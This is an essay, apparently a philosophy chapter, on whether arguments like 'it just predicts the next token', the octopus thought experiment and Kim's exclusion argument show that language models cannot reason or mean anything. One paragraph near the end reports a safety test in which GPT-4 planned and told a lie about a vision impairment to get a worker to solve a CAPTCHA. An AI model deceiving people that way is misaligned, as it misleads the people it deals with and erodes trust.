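A network trained to predict the next token might learn to reason, because reasoning improves its predictions. Suppose a model reads "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" and adds "mortal". As Grzankowski and colleagues point out, predicting the next token here is itself a logic problem. Pretraining includes a great many such problems. A debunker argues that we needn't suppose the model reasoned, because it learned to predict the next token. This argument fails the first condition, because explaining the answer by that training doesn't compete with explaining it by reasoning.

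This syllogism is so famous that the model could have memorised it instead of reasoning. It could also have used a shortcut, such as ending with whichever of "man" and "mortal" the second statement left out. We can test for the shortcut with "All men are mortal, Fido is mortal, therefore Fido is". The shortcut gives "a man", which doesn't follow, because both statements could also be true if Fido were a dog.

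The debunking explanation also fails the second condition, because knowing that the model "predicts the next token" doesn't let us predict which answer it will give. The explanation is simpler because it doesn't mention reasoning, but Grzankowski and colleagues argue that simplicity should decide between explanations only when they are otherwise equally good. They compare the debunking explanation to explaining everything people do as matter in motion, which is true whatever people do.

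They make the same argument about the Sally-Anne test, in which Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. If a model correctly answers that Sally will look in the basket, we might suppose it can keep track of what other people believe, and then expect it to pass other tests of that ability. A debunker might predict that small changes to the story will confuse the model, but that prediction comes from the idea that the model is matching superficial patterns. Next-token prediction is consistent with both ideas.

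Grzankowski and colleagues are too dismissive of explanations based on training. Such explanations helped McCoy and colleagues predict GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers. But a system that can reason may also make predictable mistakes.

When people are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah's Ark. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle about a boy whose father dies in a car crash. The surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!", and the expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother died. In both cases a familiar question seems to have triggered a familiar answer. One such mistake is weak evidence that a person or a model can't reason, though failure on most altered problems would be much stronger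 evidence.

### A report of feeling

A debunking argument is stronger when a model says that it feels lonely. Its training text contains many descriptions of loneliness written by people, so we would expect it to produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that this plausibly explains the report completely and competes with the explanation that the model is conscious.

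We can measure how much the report should change our minds with the odds form of Bayes' rule:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report if conscious) / P(report if not conscious)

Suppose a conscious model would output "I am lonely" in 90 per cent of conversations of a certain kind, and a model without consciousness would do so in only 10 per cent. That output would then multiply the odds of consciousness by nine. But if training on human text would lead a model without consciousness to output it in 90 per cent of these conversations too, the odds would not change.

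Explaining a model's reports of experience by its training removes a reason to think the model is conscious, but doesn't give us a reason to think it isn't. A model's denial could be just as uninformative, since developers can train a model to deny having feelings. Reports of experience would be much harder to explain away if they came from a model whose training text never mentioned the subject.

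Human text can also teach a model to write about logic, but the same objection does not apply there, because solving unfamiliar logic problems correctly is a large part of being able to reason. We can check the answers, and a system that gets them right must somehow keep track of what follows from what. By contrast, saying "I feel lonely" is not a large part of feeling lonely, since an actor can say it convincingly when he isn't lonely.

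### The octopus

An exclusion argument has to show that a mind requires something and that the model lacks it. The table's argument about pain supports the second claim well, since a language model has no body in the ordinary sense. But researchers disagree about whether consciousness requires a body, so the argument can't persuade anyone who doesn't already think it does.

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give a more developed argument about what models lack. Hussain and colleagues don't count it as Justaism, because Bender and Koller specify what is missing and why it matters. They distinguish the form of language, such as marks on a page, from its meaning, which connects the form to something outside language. In particular, they define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to communicate:

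M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M contains the pairs (e, i) in which someone can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. A system trained only on expressions is given none of these pairs, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn M.

They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it learns to predict B's replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place.

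The octopus may fool A as long as she only wants to chat. When she sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how it worked, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did, and A may be satisfied because she assumes there is a thought behind the words. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar request.

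The argument depends on the octopus's words having no connection to things, which philosophers call a lack of grounding. Predicting the next word in particular doesn't matter, because the octopus would be no better off if it had learned by filling in missing words in the middle of messages. Bender and Koller explicitly include models that learn this way. If the octopus had instead watched the islanders through a camera and learned to predict what they would pick up after one of them said "coconut", it would still be a predictor, but the argument would no longer apply.

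Bender and Koller limit their claim to language models, which they define as systems trained only to predict text. They accept that photographs or records of people's interactions could help a system learn some meaning. They also allow that computer code might provide partial grounding if it includes tests that pair a program's inputs with the correct outputs and developers equip the system to interpret those tests.

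Many current assistants therefore fall outside their definition, because they have also learned from images, from people's judgments of their answers, or from running programs. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that human feedback can ground even a text-only model, because the raters judge its words by a standard outside the text. This is plausible for some words, such as those in factual claims that the raters check, but less so if the raters just reward answers that sound good.

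### What text alone might teach

Some researchers have also defended models trained only on text. Millière and Buckner distinguish knowing how a word relates to other words from being able to connect it to things. Someone might know that a coconut is a fruit with a hard shell that grows on palm trees, yet not be able to pick one out at a market. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that relations between concepts determine much of what words mean, and that language models can learn these relations from text. As evidence, they point out that models' internal representations partly match people's judgments about which things are similar.

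This helps explain how a model could give good advice about a catapult. The octopus had heard only two people's messages, while a language model may have read engineering manuals. Bender and Koller reply that the amount of text makes no difference, because people always have new things to say, and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many responses. But their argument holds only if the octopus works by memorising. A system that has learned how ropes, weights and levers relate could work out a response to a new design, although it might still not recognise a rope.

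Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen offer a different reply, based on reference. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Giuseppe Peano, and her only belief about him is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it. Yet when she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano. The name refers to him when she uses it because she got it from people who use it to refer to him. A language model gets its words from the same people, so its words might refer in the same way.

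Some philosophers who accept this account of Lucy think she also needs an intention. Saul Kripke, who helped develop the theory, said that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't using it to refer to the emperor. Whether a language model can borrow a name may therefore depend on whether it can have intentions.

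### The original "stochastic parrots"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. It describes a system that stitches together pieces of language according to how they tend to combine, without reference to what they mean. Most of the paper is about the problems with making language models ever larger, such as the energy and money they use, the prejudices in huge, unexamined collections of web text, and the harm that can result when people trust fluent text that doesn't express anyone's thoughts.

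People now use "stochastic parrot" as a general dismissal, as in Aaronson's list of "justa" claims. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned about energy use and prejudice. Those warnings don't depend on the phrase, because a model that understood every word it wrote could still use too much electricity or repeat a slur.

The paper does include an exclusion argument. Bender and her co-authors claim that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind, because the model's training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might still learn to represent people's thoughts. Keeping track of what each speaker wants makes the next line of a conversation easier to predict, and post-training on people's preferences rewards a model for working out what they would like.

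That is a good answer to the claim that a language model can't have a model of the reader. It is less convincing about communicative intent, because a system could represent what a reader thinks without intending to tell the reader anything.

### Intentions and meaning

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) base their whole argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* on intentions. They claim that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have such intentions.

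Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is and assumes that by "bat" she means a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, even though her listeners' interpretation would make it true. If so, her intention helps determine what "bat" means here.

They extend this to other kinds of words. A five-year-old boy who is 130 centimetres tall is "quite tall" only if the speaker means to compare him with other boys his age. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English, so we need to know which the speaker is using. They conclude that any word could in principle mean many things, and that only a speaker's intentions and beliefs can connect it to one set of conventions. These intentions and beliefs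 needn't be conscious or easy to put into words.

The bat example supports the claim that intentions matter to what people say well, but the case against intentions in models is weaker. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model represents "bat" by the same list of numbers whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment, so nothing inside the model could settle which is meant. That is true of the list the model starts with. But Millière and Buckner explain that only older systems were limited to one fixed list for each word. In a transformer, each layer adjusts a word's numbers according to the words around it, so "bat" can have different representations in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket.

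Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models learn only to predict tokens, so any beliefs they have must be about which tokens go together, and any intentions must be to predict tokens. This argument does depend partly on prediction, and it has the same gap as the argument we began with.

They have a stronger point about how a model's answers vary. A program draws each token partly at random, so a model can contradict itself when asked the same question twice, whereas Sita's words usually express a belief she already has. Millière and Buckner have similar doubts. A model may write accurately about birds when asked to play a scientist, and claim that birds are robots when asked to play a conspiracy theorist. People's intentions to communicate are usually more stable and fit better with their other goals.

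Still, Millière and Buckner describe a case where a model seemed to have something like an intention. In a safety test, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker jokingly asked whether GPT-4 was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't reveal that it was and should make up an excuse, then told the worker it had a vision impairment. This is only an anecdote, and people had given the model its goal, but the model planned the lie as a step towards that goal and then carried it out.

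Another objection to Hattiangadi and Schoubye is that a text can have meaning even though the machine that produced it has no intentions, as a photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* does. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a model's output may get its meaning from human text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves what Carson wrote, while a language model responds only to statistical patterns. They say the model would learn the same thing if everyone's words had different meanings but the patterns stayed the same.

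That is true, but the patterns would very likely change. If "bat" meant a kind of soup, people would write about heating it and eating it with a spoon. A model that is sensitive to these patterns is therefore indirectly sensitive to what people mean, although that may not be enough to give its own words meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think we can learn true things from a chatbot's answers by reading them as if someone had written them. They borrow Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to form a picture, and imagine a trail that looks like a sentence about a bat. The ant has said nothing, but a passer-by can still read the trail as a sentence. The ant isn't predicting anything, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge its trail to be meaningless because, like a model's output, it has no suitable intention behind it.

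Even if they are right, it wouldn't follow that a model can't reason, because their conclusion is about whether its words mean anything. A system might work out that 36 plus 59 is 95 without intending to tell anyone.

### Kim's exclusion argument

If the currents in a computer explain every token, it may still seem that thoughts play no part in producing them. Jaegwon Kim developed this worry about human minds, notably in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998). Suppose a woman wants some water and reaches for a glass.

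1. The firing of certain neurons is a sufficient physical cause of her arm's movement.
2. Her desire for water is distinct from anything physical.
3. The movement doesn't have two separate sufficient causes. This can happen by coincidence, as when two bullets hit a man at once and either would have killed him, but it can't happen every time anyone does anything.
4. So her desire doesn't cause the movement.

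Philosophers call this the exclusion argument, although in Grzankowski and colleagues' terms it is closer to a superfluity argument, because the physical cause seems to make the mental one unnecessary. If we replace the neurons with the currents in a chip, the argument becomes that no belief could cause a model's answer. But Kim made the argument about people, and nothing in it makes it weaker for them than for a computer.

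Kim's argument is also a problem for the descriptions that debunkers prefer, such as matrix multiplication. The currents in a chip carry out the multiplication, and if they leave nothing for beliefs to cause, it is hard to see why they would leave anything for the multiplication to cause. Kim denied that his argument ruled out the causes studied by every science above basic physics, but someone who uses it to dismiss a model's beliefs needs to explain why it doesn't also rule out the arithmetic as a cause.

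Philosophers have several ways to avoid Kim's conclusion. Grzankowski and colleagues note that many would rather accept that actions have two sufficient causes than deny that wants and beliefs cause actions. Jerry Fodor wrote that "it's the end of the world" if his wanting something isn't literally responsible for his reaching for it.

Yablo gave a better answer with his pigeon example. Being scarlet is one way of being red, so the target's scarlet colour and its redness don't compete as causes of the pigeon's peck. If the firing of those neurons is one way of wanting water, the desire and the neurons needn't compete either.

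Kim preferred to reject the second step for beliefs and desires. If we define a desire for water by what it does, such as making someone look for a drink, then whatever does this in the woman's brain is her desire, and there is only one cause. He didn't think this could work for the way thirst feels. Under the same approach, a model could have beliefs if some state of its network did what beliefs do, but this would leave open whether the model felt anything.

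### What a failed objection leaves open

Refuting the argument "it's just a predictor, so it can't think" doesn't show that a language model can think. Similarly, calling a piano a collection of hammers and strings doesn't rule out harmony, but it doesn't show that the piano can play a chord either, because the same description fits a piano with broken strings. Hussain and colleagues don't argue that language models think, and say that settling the question would require choosing between definitions of cognition.

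Grzankowski and colleagues argue that because people so readily attribute beliefs and desires to chatbots, we have some reason to do the same until evidence counts against it. They mean belief in an undemanding sense, which requires an internal state that represents something and affects the system's behaviour as a belief would. They are much more cautious about consciousness.

People's readiness to attribute understanding to a chatbot is weak evidence that it understands. In the 1960s, people attributed understanding to ELIZA, a chatbot that worked by very simple rules, and Grzankowski and colleagues acknowledge that its users were fooled. Hussain and colleagues also warn of the opposite tendency, to think human abilities are so special that no other system could have them. We can't correct for either tendency by asking people how a conversation with a chatbot felt.

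It helps to say which ability we are asking about. Millière and Buckner avoid the word "understanding" because people disagree so much about what it covers. A model could have some of the following without the others: solving new logic problems, knowing how words relate, recognising a coconut, intending to tell someone something and feeling lonely. The experiment in which researchers swapped Texas for California is good evidence that a model was using a representation of the state, but it is no evidence that the model wanted to inform anyone or felt anything.
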